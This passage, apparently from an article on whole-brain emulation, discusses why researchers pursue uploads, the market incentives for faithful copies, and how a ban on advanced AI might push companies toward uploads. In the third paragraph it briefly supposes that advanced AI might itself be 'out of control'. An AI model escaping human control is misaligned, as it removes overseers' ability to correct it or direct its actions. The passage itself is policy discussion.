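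The speed of AI progress has already changed some people's reasons for working on emulation. Schons was at first interested in it mainly as a way to reduce the risks of advanced AI, since a system that thought like a person might share human values. By January 2026 he was less sure of this and put more weight on emulation's value for science and medicine. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible.

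If AI does come first, companies will have little reason to deploy an unstable upload. The processors needed to run one could run more than a thousand copies of an advanced AI model, which would probably do better work. The people who still wanted uploads would mostly want a particular human mind. They might be patients hoping to survive, families who missed someone, or scientists studying mental illness. These customers would care more about fidelity than output, so competition would encourage developers to make more faithful copies.

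A flawed upload would also find it harder to do great harm in a world that already had more capable AI, because security teams could use AI to watch it and its skills would no longer be exceptional. If that AI was itself out of control, a few unstable uploads would add little to the danger.

A ban on more advanced AI could bring the old dangers back, because companies that could no longer improve their AI might turn to uploads as a legal source of extra intelligence. The first to succeed would again gain a large advantage. Benson-Tilsen also fears that emulation projects would weaken such a ban by discovering powerful algorithms in the brain, intentionally or not. Governments that restricted advanced AI would need to decide whether the same rules covered enhanced uploads and partial models of the brain.
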